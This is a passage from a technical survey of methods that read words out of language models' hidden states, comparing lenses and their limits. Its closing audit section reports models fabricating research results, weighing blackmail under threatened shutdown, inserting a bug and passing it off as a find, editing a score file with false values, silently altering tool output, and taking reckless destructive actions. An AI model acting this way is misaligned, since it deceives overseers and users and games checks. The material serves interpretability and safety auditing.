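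Public versions explain less of the state than Anthropic's does. *Oracle Lens*, released by agu18dec on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes several for Qwen3.6-27B. Each is a lightly retrained copy of the model that receives a hidden state in a marked slot and lists phrases. The version used in the release's own evaluations explains 18.3% of the whitened variance at layer 44 with eight phrases. The decompositions that supplied its training labels explain 48.3%, so the phrases in the dictionary could describe the states much better than the retrained model has learned to. Doubling the number of labels from 100,000 to 200,000 didn't help.

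In a related release, *Oracle Lens (AO)* (2026), reinforcement learning modestly raised the variance explained, from 12.0% to 15.5%. That release's reward allows at most four concepts per state, so these figures aren't comparable with the 18.3%.

### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues tested the template lens and showed how much a fixed list leaves out. They also developed Concept Lens, which doesn't require training another model. The model under study generates candidate phrases, and a separate step scores each one against the hidden state.

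The main example is a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but it has no entry for "black hole".

1. **Propose.** Concept Lens takes possible first tokens from the top 100 in the J-lens readout. For each one, it shows the model the original prompt, followed by a sentence about the concept that the prompt brings to mind. The sentence breaks off after the chosen token, such as "black", and the model completes the phrase with up to three more tokens. At most 25 candidates remain for each layer.
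2. **Build a vector.** Each candidate goes into the same carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states an unrelated fact, "The capital of France is Paris." Concept Lens records the model's states while it processes this fact.
3. **Move the vector.** Ridge regression carries it from the layer where these states come from to the layer being read.
4. **Score.** Concept Lens compares the vector with the original hidden state and ranks the phrase together with all the tokens in the vocabulary.

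The second step relies on the model keeping "black hole" in its states while it processes the sentence about Paris. The sentence never changes, so whatever the states have in common across candidates must come from the carrier prompt. Concept Lens removes it by subtracting an average:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ of the fact when the prompt contains the phrase $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position for 300 other words. Each of these words is a single token, so it has a J-lens direction. The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger at positions where the words' vectors agree best with those directions.

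Moving the vector to another layer means finding one that would have the same effect on the output layer. If $J_c$ is the J-lens matrix for the layer of the carrier states and $J_\ell$ the one for the layer being read, the new vector is the $v$ that minimises

$$\|J_\ell v - J_c v_C\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

The second term, which makes this a ridge regression, penalises long vectors. Suppose the desired effect $J_c v_C$ is (4, 1), and $J_\ell$ multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1. The vector (2, 10) would match this effect exactly, but most of it lies in a direction that barely affects the output. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the value Gong and colleagues' rule gives for this matrix, the result is (1.99, 3.33). Its effect is (3.98, 0.33), so the first coordinate is almost unchanged and the second falls to a third of its desired value.

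The score is the cosine similarity between the phrase and the state, both taken to the output layer, up to a factor that all entries share:

$$\text{score}(C) = \cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v),\ \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Ordinary tokens get the same kind of score from their rows in the unembedding matrix, so a row with a large norm gives no advantage. How likely the model was to write a phrase affects only whether the phrase becomes a candidate. In the example, "black hole" gets the highest score. Concept Lens also works with the R-lens, whose map replaces $J$ throughout.

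### How often it finds the right phrase

The main test uses the five models and 2,400 prompts on which Gong and colleagues tested the template lens. A lens succeeds if it ranks the concept in the top ten at any layer within a range chosen beforehand. The range contains between 26 and 52 layers, depending on the model. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Lens | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten when the concept is supplied |
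|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The template lens scored low mainly because its list lacked most of the concepts. When a concept was among the candidates, it reached the top ten 84% of the time with the template lens, 84% with Concept Lens using the J-lens and 88% with Concept Lens using the R-lens (the second column divided by the first). Concept Lens therefore does better in the full test almost entirely because its candidates include the right phrase more often.

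The last column adds the right concept to the candidates in every case. Concept Lens then scores 15 points higher than the template lens, but the comparison favors it. In Concept Lens, the right concept competes with the vocabulary and at most 25 other candidates per layer, while in the template lens it also competes with the 38,400 listed entries. Some of the gap may therefore come from fewer competing entries rather than better vectors.

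Concept Lens also uses the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the whole concept in 89.9% of cases. Gong and colleagues then left out the first-token clues and had the model propose concepts from the prompt alone. With R-lens scoring, the average top-ten rate fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%. In Qwen3.6-27B, removing the clues raised the rate from 40.3% to 52.8%.

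The wording of the prompt matters too. For three of the models, Gong and colleagues reworded 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, each ending with a request to give only the answer. With the J-lens, the top-ten rate was 31% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% to 56% for Gemma-3-12B, but at most 4% for Qwen3-14B. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept with these prompts. If so, the lens may miss the concept because it isn't there, but the test can't distinguish this from a failed readout.

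### Whether the score reads the state or the prompt

The scoring step should reject a plausible phrase that the model guessed from the prompt if the hidden state doesn't support it. To test this, Gong and colleagues paired prompts that ask for the same kind of answer about different concepts. They merged the two candidate lists for each pair, kept every phrase's vector fixed, and swapped only the hidden states. They used only pairs where the model had proposed both concepts without help, which left 98 to 204 pairs per model.

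A prompt's concept reached the top ten in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, when the state came from that prompt, and in 1% to 10% when it came from the other prompt. The score therefore depends strongly on the state, whereas the broccoli answers could reflect a common association regardless of the state.

This still doesn't show that the model had worked out the concept. A state that represents only the clues, such as strong gravity and trapped light, might also resemble the vector for "black hole". Another test by Gong and colleagues suggests how much the clues alone reveal. It compared ranking the same candidates by R-lens score with ranking them by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt, which doesn't require reading any hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score put the right concept in the top ten in 98% of cases, compared with 71% for likelihood. In Llama-3.3-70B,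 the figures were 90% and 88%. In Qwen3-14B, likelihood ranked the right concept first more often, in 33% of cases compared with 20%. The score also had an advantage because it used the best layer for each prompt, while likelihood gave only one ranking.

Cases where the text itself offers few clues would be a better demonstration, and Gong and colleagues show a few. One phrase appears in both a sarcastic and a sincere conversation, and "humour or irony" ranks 3rd in the sarcastic one and 4,930th in the sincere one. In another example, the model answers "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. The readout favors "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one, a difference that the identical answers don't show. These are individual examples, and there is no count of how often the readout indicates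 a contradiction in a consistent puzzle.

### Whether the vectors represent whole phrases

Gong and colleagues also used the carrier prompt to produce vectors for split words such as "airport", in a test that checks the vectors separately from the proposals. For 98.0% to 99.8% of the words, depending on the model, the vector was closest to the original word's J-lens direction. The average similarity to the wrong words was very close to zero.

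The match is far from perfect, however. After transport with the R-lens, the median cosine similarity between a vector and the word's row in the unembedding matrix was between 0.34 and 0.45 in the three models tested. Unrelated words score near zero, so this is enough to pick out the word, but closely related phrases could be harder to separate.

A harder test used 37 pairs of phrases that begin with the same token, as "black hole" and "black coffee" do. To pass, a method had to rank each phrase above the other on that phrase's own prompt. Concept Lens passed for 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. The first token's direction can't distinguish any of the pairs, and averaging all the token directions worked for only 7 to 18 pairs in the three smaller models. The Concept Lens vectors clearly contain more than the first token, but they still failed for at least one phrase in 11 to 18 pairs.

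### Swapping whole phrases

The same vectors can test whether a model uses a phrase. For each pair of prompts, Gong and colleagues removed one concept's direction from the last 12 positions of its prompt and added the other concept's direction at the last few positions. They took the strength of the addition from the other prompt's state rather than tuning it to get the desired answer. The table shows averages over the five models. A swap counts as clean if the new answer is in the model's top ten and the old one is not.

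| Change to the state | New answer in top ten | Old answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, remove and add | 46.0% | 16.2% | 39.8% |
| Concept Lens, add only | 40.3% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Concept Lens, remove only | 4.5% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| Template lens, remove and add | 15.7% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
| Random direction, add only | 3.4% | 93.9% | 1.3% |

The Concept Lens rows use J-lens transport. With the R-lens, the average rate of clean swaps was 41.5%. With the J-lens, the rate ranged from 15.7% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59.0% in Llama-3.3-70B.

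Removing the old concept without adding the new one usually stops the model from giving the old answer but doesn't make it give the new one, as expected if the model needed the concept. No matching test removed a random direction, so some of this effect could be general damage to the model. General damage is harder to accept as an explanation for the new answers that appear when the new concept replaces the old one.

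But these vectors may contain more than the concept. By the time the model processes the sentence about Paris, it has read "black hole" and may have retrieved facts about them, including the event horizon. Swapping in such a vector could then supply part of the answer directly. Anthropic's researchers tested a similar possibility for the J-lens by swapping concepts and answers at different depths, and the same test would be useful here.

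### Costs and a direct comparison

Gong and colleagues also compared the resources needed for Qwen3.6-27B. The preparation figures exclude fitting a J-lens, and those for the oracle lens are extrapolated from trial runs.

| Lens | Layers | Preparation (A100 GPU hours) | Storage | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | 5 GiB | 4.4 s |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30, plus $1,500–$2,000 for passages | 43 GiB | 0.56 s |
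| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 | 169 GiB | 5.1 s |

Concept Lens needs by far the least setup, but it has to propose phrases and build their vectors anew for each prompt. This hardly matters for a few prompts, but stored directions are better for scanning millions of states for a known set of phrases. An oracle lens can also read several layers at once. One of agu18dec's versions reads eleven layers, from 20 to 60, and explains almost as much variance on average as the best single-layer version.

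Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with a public oracle lens on all 2,400 prompts, applying both to the same state of Qwen3.6-27B, after layer 44. Each method could give ten phrases. The oracle lens's phrases included the right concept for about 52 prompts (2.17%), compared with about 26 (1.08%) for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 67 (2.79%) with the R-lens. When a phrase had to match the concept's name exactly, the rates for Concept Lens stayed the same, but the oracle lens's rate fell to 0.38% because it often gives descriptions instead of names.

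All three methods did badly, probably because layer 44 is too early. In this model, the first tokens of the concepts become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60. The methods also had different information, since Concept Lens used the prompt to propose its phrases and the oracle lens received only the hidden state.

The results are very different for the other public version, which scored 0.89 on multi-hop questions, as *Oracle Lens (AO)* reports. That version had additional reinforcement learning and can read eleven layers. Its evaluation also used different prompts, and a judge decided whether its phrases expressed the concept. The two sets of results therefore don't show which method finds more. A fair comparison would run both on the same prompts, at the layers where each works best, and with the same rule for a correct answer.

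## What a list of words cannot report

A readout can omit information in a hidden state or show it in a misleading form. Longer vocabulary items help when the omitted concept has a name that spans several tokens, but much of what a model computes with never appears in a readout under any name.

### How much of a state the words account for

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimated how many word directions are active at once by rebuilding Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states from more and more J-lens directions. The count stopped when another word direction improved the reconstruction less than another random direction would. In the middle layers, the median count was about 25. Those directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

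Most of the variance therefore lies outside the readable words. The researchers also found that only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features point along J-lens directions. The others mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

Twenty-five directions also represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several can represent one idea together. After the model has read only the word "shark", the J-lens lists "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far rank in the top 25 at any given comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two do at a single layer.

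A direction that accounts for little of the variance can still matter. Variance measures how much the states differ along a direction, but later layers may amplify a small difference or shrink a large one. Suppose a state has a component of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. The second makes up about 1% of the state's squared length. If the next layer multiplies the first component by 0.1 and the second by 10, they become 1 and 10, so the second is now ten times as large as the first.

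Sonnet 4.5's weights seem to treat word directions in this way. The researchers fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output vector. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. Directions that the previous layer's neurons write to showed no such increase. These figures are approximate because a lone direction is an unusual input for an MLP. The swap experiments with concept vectors are consistent with this result. Swapping the readable part, which held only 6–7% of a vector's variance, changed the model's report far more often than swapping the rest.

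In the earlier middle layers, the sparse-autoencoder features closest to the J-space were amplified even more than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that J-lens directions only approximate the directions the model uses, partly because each J-lens direction has to stand for a single token.

### The first third of the layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the number of active word directions is close to zero, and the token scores look much like random noise. The J-lens's word directions also lie in a small part of the space at these depths. If the directions for "spider" and "violin" nearly coincide, the lens can't distinguish the two words, whatever the state contains.

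Either the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they contain it in a form that an averaged Jacobian can't decode. Statistics computed with the J-lens can't show which is true, so the researchers ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a mixture of two countries. Instead of one country's embedding, the model received

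$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two names and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At each layer, the researchers measured how far the resulting state $h_\alpha$ lay along the line from the state for pure B to the state for pure A:

$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, it rose smoothly with $\alpha$ in the early layers. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped from one to the other at some value of $\alpha$. From this depth, the model seems to represent one country or the other rather than a blend. J-lens readouts also start to make sense here, so the change at this depth is not just an artefact of the lens.

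But a model can represent a word before it has resolved an ambiguity, so the test doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no words. In the same experiment, when the input was a single country, the J-lens began to show the country's name after a few layers. Blank and colleagues' R-lens also gave clearer readouts than the J-lens in the early layers of most models. The early gap probably comes partly from the lens and partly from the model, which has not yet computed much beyond the current token.

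### Information the model uses without the word

A model may need to represent which language a text is in, both to continue the text and to answer questions about it. Anthropic's researchers used eight passages to test whether the model relies on the same representation for both tasks. One passage was in Spanish, and they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the question's tokens.

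After the swap, the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and asked for the currency before the euro, it answered "franc" instead of "peseta". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language in nearly every trial and left the other two tasks largely unaffected.

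"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it. The model may have continued in Spanish by drawing on states that the swap hadn't touched, such as those of the passage itself. A second experiment avoids this problem by applying the swap at every position.

This experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue one, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. The table shows three tasks with one of the passages. The second column shows how many positions had a number among the J-lens's top three tokens. The swap replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

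| Task | Positions showing a number | Result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Lines break at about the right width | No change |
| Give the line length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The swap's lack of effect on the line breaks is weak evidence by itself, because the readout contained hardly any count to swap. The model's correct line breaks are better evidence, because to make them it must represent the length in some form that the J-lens doesn't show. It seems to convert this into number words when a question requires them. In the third task, the number words appear in the readout although the model never writes a number.

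The same happens with grammar and style. In one text, the next word has to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, Sonnet 4.5 gives "unacceptable", but "adjective" doesn't appear in the J-lens readouts. When asked for the next word's part of speech instead, the model gives the correct answer, and words for "adjective" appear in the readouts at three positions in the same text. The researchers found similar differences for tense, register, tone, grammatical number and British or American spelling. In every case, the model's predictions fitted the property whether or not the property's name appeared in the readouts.

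The researchers repeated their ablation of the most active J-lens directions, which removes the readable words, on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammaticality or finding an answer in a given passage. It reduced performance on translation, summarisation, analogies, trivia and sonnet writing to well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read them from the text.

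The ablation spared likely output words, so in classification tasks it may have left answer labels such as "positive" intact. That could explain some of the unaffected scores, but not the line breaks.

The researchers suggest that a model needs readable words when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt asks for, but not for routine processing. Their examples fit this explanation, but they chose many of those tasks because the difference was clear, and they have no way to predict whether a new task will need readable words. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using some piece of information.

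### What a word readout misses in an image

Models that accept images have hidden states for image patches as well as for pieces of text. Words such as "feathers" could describe many of the patch states, but the logit lens gives mostly noise for them in the early layers.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found a better readout by studying how such models read printed text, a task called optical character recognition (OCR). They placed random words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and used the logit lens to see which attention heads output the right word. When they disabled the top 10% of these heads by replacing their outputs with an average, the model could no longer do the task.

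These heads turned out to do more than read. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". An attention head multiplies the state it attends to by one matrix, $W_V$, and writes the result to the current position through another, $W_O$. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for all the selected heads:

$$L = \sum_{i} W_O^{(i)}\, W_V^{(i)}$$

They then scored a state in the usual way, as $W_U\,\text{norm}(Lh)$. The matrix $L$ replaces the transport map, but it comes directly from the model's weights and is the same for every layer.

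With this map, the readouts made sense from layer 0, before the language model has processed the image. Feucht and colleagues then tested the method on photographs with known contents from COCO, a standard collection, comparing each object's highest score in images with and without that object. The new lens separated the two groups almost perfectly across the layers, whereas the logit lens did so well only in late ones. The new lens was worse at locating objects than at detecting them. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the object's true outline, it scored 0.19 in Qwen3-VL-8B, against 0.16 for the logit lens. One possible reason is that these models store information about the whole image at seemingly arbitrary positions.

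The researchers also used the map in reverse, to get directions for editing the image states. They replaced "ant" with "iPod" in the states for a close-up of an ant, and Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem. This is evidence that the model uses these directions for more than reading text. But the model described the iPod as glossy and reddish-brown, like the ant, so the states still contained details of the insect's appearance that the word "ant" leaves out.

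Feucht and colleagues didn't test the J-lens, so their results show a gap in the plain logit lens, but not necessarily in every word readout. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) did include the J-lens when they compared words with pictures.

They studied models that can both answer questions and generate images. Their method, the V-Lens, takes a hidden state from a text question and inserts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then draws the picture with its own image generator. Before the insertion, the V-Lens adjusts the state to its new layer:

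$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h-\mu_\ell)}{\|D(h-\mu_\ell)\|}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average states at the original layer and the insertion layer. The diagonal matrix $D$ rescales each coordinate to its usual spread at the insertion layer, and $s_R$ is the usual distance between a state at that layer and $\mu_R$.

One question is which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The models answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the state at "animal" produces a picture of one. The table shows for how many such questions each method recovered the unnamed object. The word lenses succeeded if they ranked the object's name in their top ten, and the pictures succeeded if a panel of three other models recognised the object in at least two of three drawings. The first number in each cell is for the last word of the description, such as "animal", at the insertion layer. The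 second is for the best later token and layer.

| Model (questions) | Pictures | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (15) | 10, 5 | 1, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Show-o2 (15) | 10, 12 | 0, 8 | 0, 7 |
| SenseNova-U1 (14) | 10, 13 | 4, 14 | 0, 13 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 (12) | 8, 1 | Not tested | 1, 8 |

The pictures did much better at the description's last word, but the comparison favours them. Braun and colleagues picked the insertion layer because drawing works well there. In BAGEL, it is layer 8 of 28, where one would not expect much from a word lens. The panel also chose from a few options, whereas the object's name had to rank above nearly every other token in the vocabulary. At later tokens, neither kind of readout is better overall. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object in eight questions and the pictures showed it in one, so a picture that fails to show the object is no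 better evidence that the information is missing than a word list that omits it.

A picture could also come from the clues in the question, without the model having identified the object. To test how closely the pictures follow the context, Braun and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of descriptions, with both descriptions in each pair ending in the same word. One pair describes an elephant and a tree, and both descriptions end in "trunk". The models drew both objects correctly for only two to eight pairs.

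Some evidence suggests that the pictured content affects the answers. Braun and colleagues trained Show-o2 so that its states produced correct pictures of objects after an event, such as brown toast after white bread had been in the toaster. This raised the share of those stories it answered correctly from 36% to 50%, although the training never used the text answers. Training on incorrect pictures didn't help. In HunyuanImage-3.0, however, training on correct pictures raised the share from 40% to 51%, and training on incorrect ones raised it to 48%, so the improvement there may have little to do with what the pictures show.

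Anthropic's researchers had predicted that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart to the words that can be read from their hidden states. Braun and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but an image generator's ability to turn a hidden state into a picture doesn't mean that the rest of the model reasons with pictures.

### Words without their relations

The readouts so far left something out. Others contain the right words but don't show what the model is doing with them.

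A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those words are related, though a reader will probably take it to mean that a spider has eight legs. Each score is a separate inner product, and a decomposition into word directions is a sum, so the order of its terms makes no difference. A list with "spider", "ant" and "bite" could be the same whichever animal bit the other. The model may well represent who bit whom, but the list doesn't show it. Longer phrases can express some relations, and the order in which words appear across layers can help, as it did for the steps of the arithmetic problem.

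Some relations may not be in any single state. Braun and colleagues gave their models texts such as "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it." They tried to draw the red car from the state at "it" alone, comparing each text with a version in another colour or pattern. The pictures never showed the right colour or pattern on the right object in both versions. When they inserted the states at "red" and "it" together, Show-o2 succeeded for five of eight new pairs, but the three other models succeeded for at most three of seven. SenseNova-U1 often put the colour on a different object. The model may leave the colour at "red" and retrieve it through attention only when needed. If so, no readout of the state at "it" would show the connection.

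A readout also doesn't show why a word appears in it. When Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". Without such an instruction, the target words in these tests almost never appeared. But in a wider test, just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the readout nearly as often as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. Calling the concept irrelevant made it appear less often, but didn't remove it completely. A reader who sees "orange" therefore can't tell whether the model is following an instruction, failing to follow one, or only responding to a mention of the concept.

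A word in the readout may not even refer to anything the model has read. The experiment with word lists also included lists of 80 words from a single category, such as animals. Once the model had read the first few words, nearly all 80 ranked in the J-lens's top 25 at some middle layer, including ones it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing "animal" through the names of many animals, so it would be a serious mistake to read each name as a separate thought.

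Some readouts make no sense to a reader. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives three possible reasons: noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts without a single-token name, and real content that people fail to recognise. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Readers may also find meaning in lists that have none, as Geva and colleagues' students did with some of the tokens from random vectors.

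### Why the labels lean towards one language

The words in a readout are often in a different language from the text. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to study this in Llama-3, which learned mostly from English. They gave the model the beginnings of Chinese sentences and compared the scores of the actual next token and its English translation. In early layers, neither scored better than chance. From layer 17 until just before the output, the English token scored higher, even though the model was about to write Chinese.

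To look at whole readouts instead of chosen words, Wu and colleagues estimated how strongly each hidden state $h$ points to a language $z$:

$$p(z \mid h) \propto \sum_w p(z \mid w)\; p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

The first factor is the probability that token $w$ comes from that language, based on how often the token occurs in each language's texts. The second is the token's probability under the logit lens.

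When Llama-2 and Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens showed mostly English words in their middle layers. It showed mostly Chinese words in the middle layers of Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, when that model processed English text. So the labels tend to be in the language that dominated the training data, which for many models is English. The text used to fit a J-lens can change the language of its readout, but that can't explain these results because the logit lens isn't fitted to any text.

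No language clearly dominated in BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced. Most of its top tokens were symbols with no obvious meaning. Even so, its middle-layer states for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, as in the other models. BLOOM therefore seems to represent meaning in a form that its languages share, but the logit lens has no readable label for it. (Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM in general, so a better lens might give one.)

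It is risky to conclude from these labels that a model "thinks in English", because they show only which tokens' directions a hidden state is closest to. Wu and colleagues found that interventions using English words affect outputs in other languages, so the closeness to English isn't merely a side effect. But a shared representation that lies near English words would also explain this result.

The labels can also hide distinctions that their language doesn't make. In an image with a mobile phone and a landline, Feucht and colleagues found that the English token "phone" scored high on both. A Chinese word for mobile phones scored high only on the mobile, and another Chinese word that usually means a landline scored high only on the landline. The labels from Qwen3-VL models were often Chinese anyway.

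Code produces a similar effect. After a comma in a Python list of numbers, the middle layers of Llama-2 often decode to "and", as if the list were an English sentence. A programmer could easily mistake this for Python's logical operator `and`, although the model is about to write the next number.

### Testing a lens without knowing the right answer

To measure how often a lens is right, researchers need to know what a hidden state represents, and they usually infer this from the prompt. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" implies "spider". But the model may have learned a shortcut that lets it answer without representing a spider.

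The usual test counts a readout as correct if it contains the implied word. This test gives the wrong result in two of the four possible cases.

| | Readout contains "spider" | Readout doesn't contain "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Model represents "spider" | Correct, counts as a success | Wrong, counts as a failure |
| Model doesn't represent it | Wrong, counts as a success | Correct, counts as a failure |

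A lens's score can therefore be too low or too high. Comparing two lenses on the same prompts helps with the bottom-right case, because that case lowers both scores. It doesn't help with the bottom-left case, where a lens that infers "spider" from clues about webs would score higher than one that doesn't.

Braun and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. This removes cases where the model plainly lacked the knowledge, but not cases where it reached the correct answer through a shortcut.

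Swaps are more informative than a list of words. Anthropic's swaps succeeded on 70% of two-hop prompts in Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the implied concept was present in at least that many. The other 30% could have failed because the model used a shortcut, the swap was too weak, or the concept was represented along other directions.

Evidence obtained without the lens helps to rule out circular reasoning. In the arithmetic example, a test that didn't use a lens located 21 and 42 at about the same depths as the J-lens did. Agreement between words and pictures could also help, since they are produced in different ways. In SenseNova-U1, both showed the unnamed object at later tokens in almost every question. But both could still depend on the same clues.

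Another approach is to choose inputs that leave less room for interpretation, which is why Feucht and colleagues started with printed text. A picture of a bird could correspond to "animal", "feathers" or "small", but the printed letters b-i-r-d have one correct transcription, and a model that produces it must have represented the word somewhere. Object labels are less certain, because a photograph may contain a backpack that the model did not represent.

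False readings need a different test, using inputs where there is nothing to find. The bug-free files in *What one activation says about a silent bug* are one example, since any bug reported in them must be false. For most concepts, it is harder to write a text that is certain not to evoke them, and even an instruction not to think of something can make it appear in the readout.

All these tests start from a word that a researcher has chosen. They can show that a lens missed "spider", but they can't measure how much the lens missed that nobody thought to look for.

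## Word readouts in safety audits

In a safety audit, researchers look for harmful behaviour in a model and try to find out what led to it. Unlike in the tests with "spider", they usually don't know which word to expect. A readout can suggest an explanation they hadn't considered, but they then need other evidence to check it. The work has three steps:

1. Choose positions and layers. A long transcript has thousands of positions, so auditors concentrate on those where the model is about to act, such as the last token before its reply, and on the middle layers.
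2. Look for words that the visible text doesn't contain. "Scandal" in the readout of an email about a scandal may be no more than an echo.
3. Test the interpretation. The auditor can change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes, compare the transcript with a harmless one, or read the same state with another method.

### Readouts from Claude transcripts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes six cases from Anthropic's audits. In one, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model searched for interpretability research, and the agent returned made-up results claiming Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described research progress it had invented.

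At a position inside the search results, the J-lens's top tokens included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Opus 4.5 had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a document or web page to manipulate the model that reads it. This would explain why it left the results out, but not why it made up others. Nanda had not thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

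In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The J-lens shows "leverage" and "scandal" as the model reads about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement, and "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before the model replies.

These words show that the model had recognised an opportunity for blackmail, but not that it intended to use it. In 180 ordinary runs of the test, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail. The readouts come from the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they are the same in every run of that prompt and couldn't be used to tell which runs end in blackmail.

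The other four cases come from audits of Opus 4.6. In a coding session, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

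A third case shows how easily a reader could misinterpret such a word. A calculator tool gave a wrong result, and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. "Hiding" appeared when the model called the tool, before the wrong result came back, so there was nothing to hide yet. Anthropic's researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 also draws on the model's hidden states. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Its summary doesn't name the method behind this finding, so the finding isn't evidence for or against word readouts.

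### An automated investigator

The case studies rely on people reading the lists. Anthropic's researchers also gave J-lens readouts to an automated investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6. It assessed 18 claims about what a model had represented during six transcripts, and could request the top 25 tokens from one middle layer at any position. A judge scored each answer out of ten, with five points for correctness and five for the quality of the evidence.

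On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA, which describes hidden states in sentences. On the other two, it did worse with the J-lens, averaging 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. In one of these, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model answered in Russian. According to the NLA, the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens there.

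The comparison favours the NLA because the answers counted as correct came from earlier NLA findings. If the early Russian representation had been an NLA error, the J-lens would have lost points for not showing something that wasn't there.

### Two models trained to misbehave

A better test uses a model with a hidden tendency that researchers know about because they put it there. The first such model, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, learned to cheat on programming tasks. It trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then practised in coding environments that rewarded cheating. It also began to misbehave in ways it had not been directly trained to. Later safety training removed only some of this misbehaviour.

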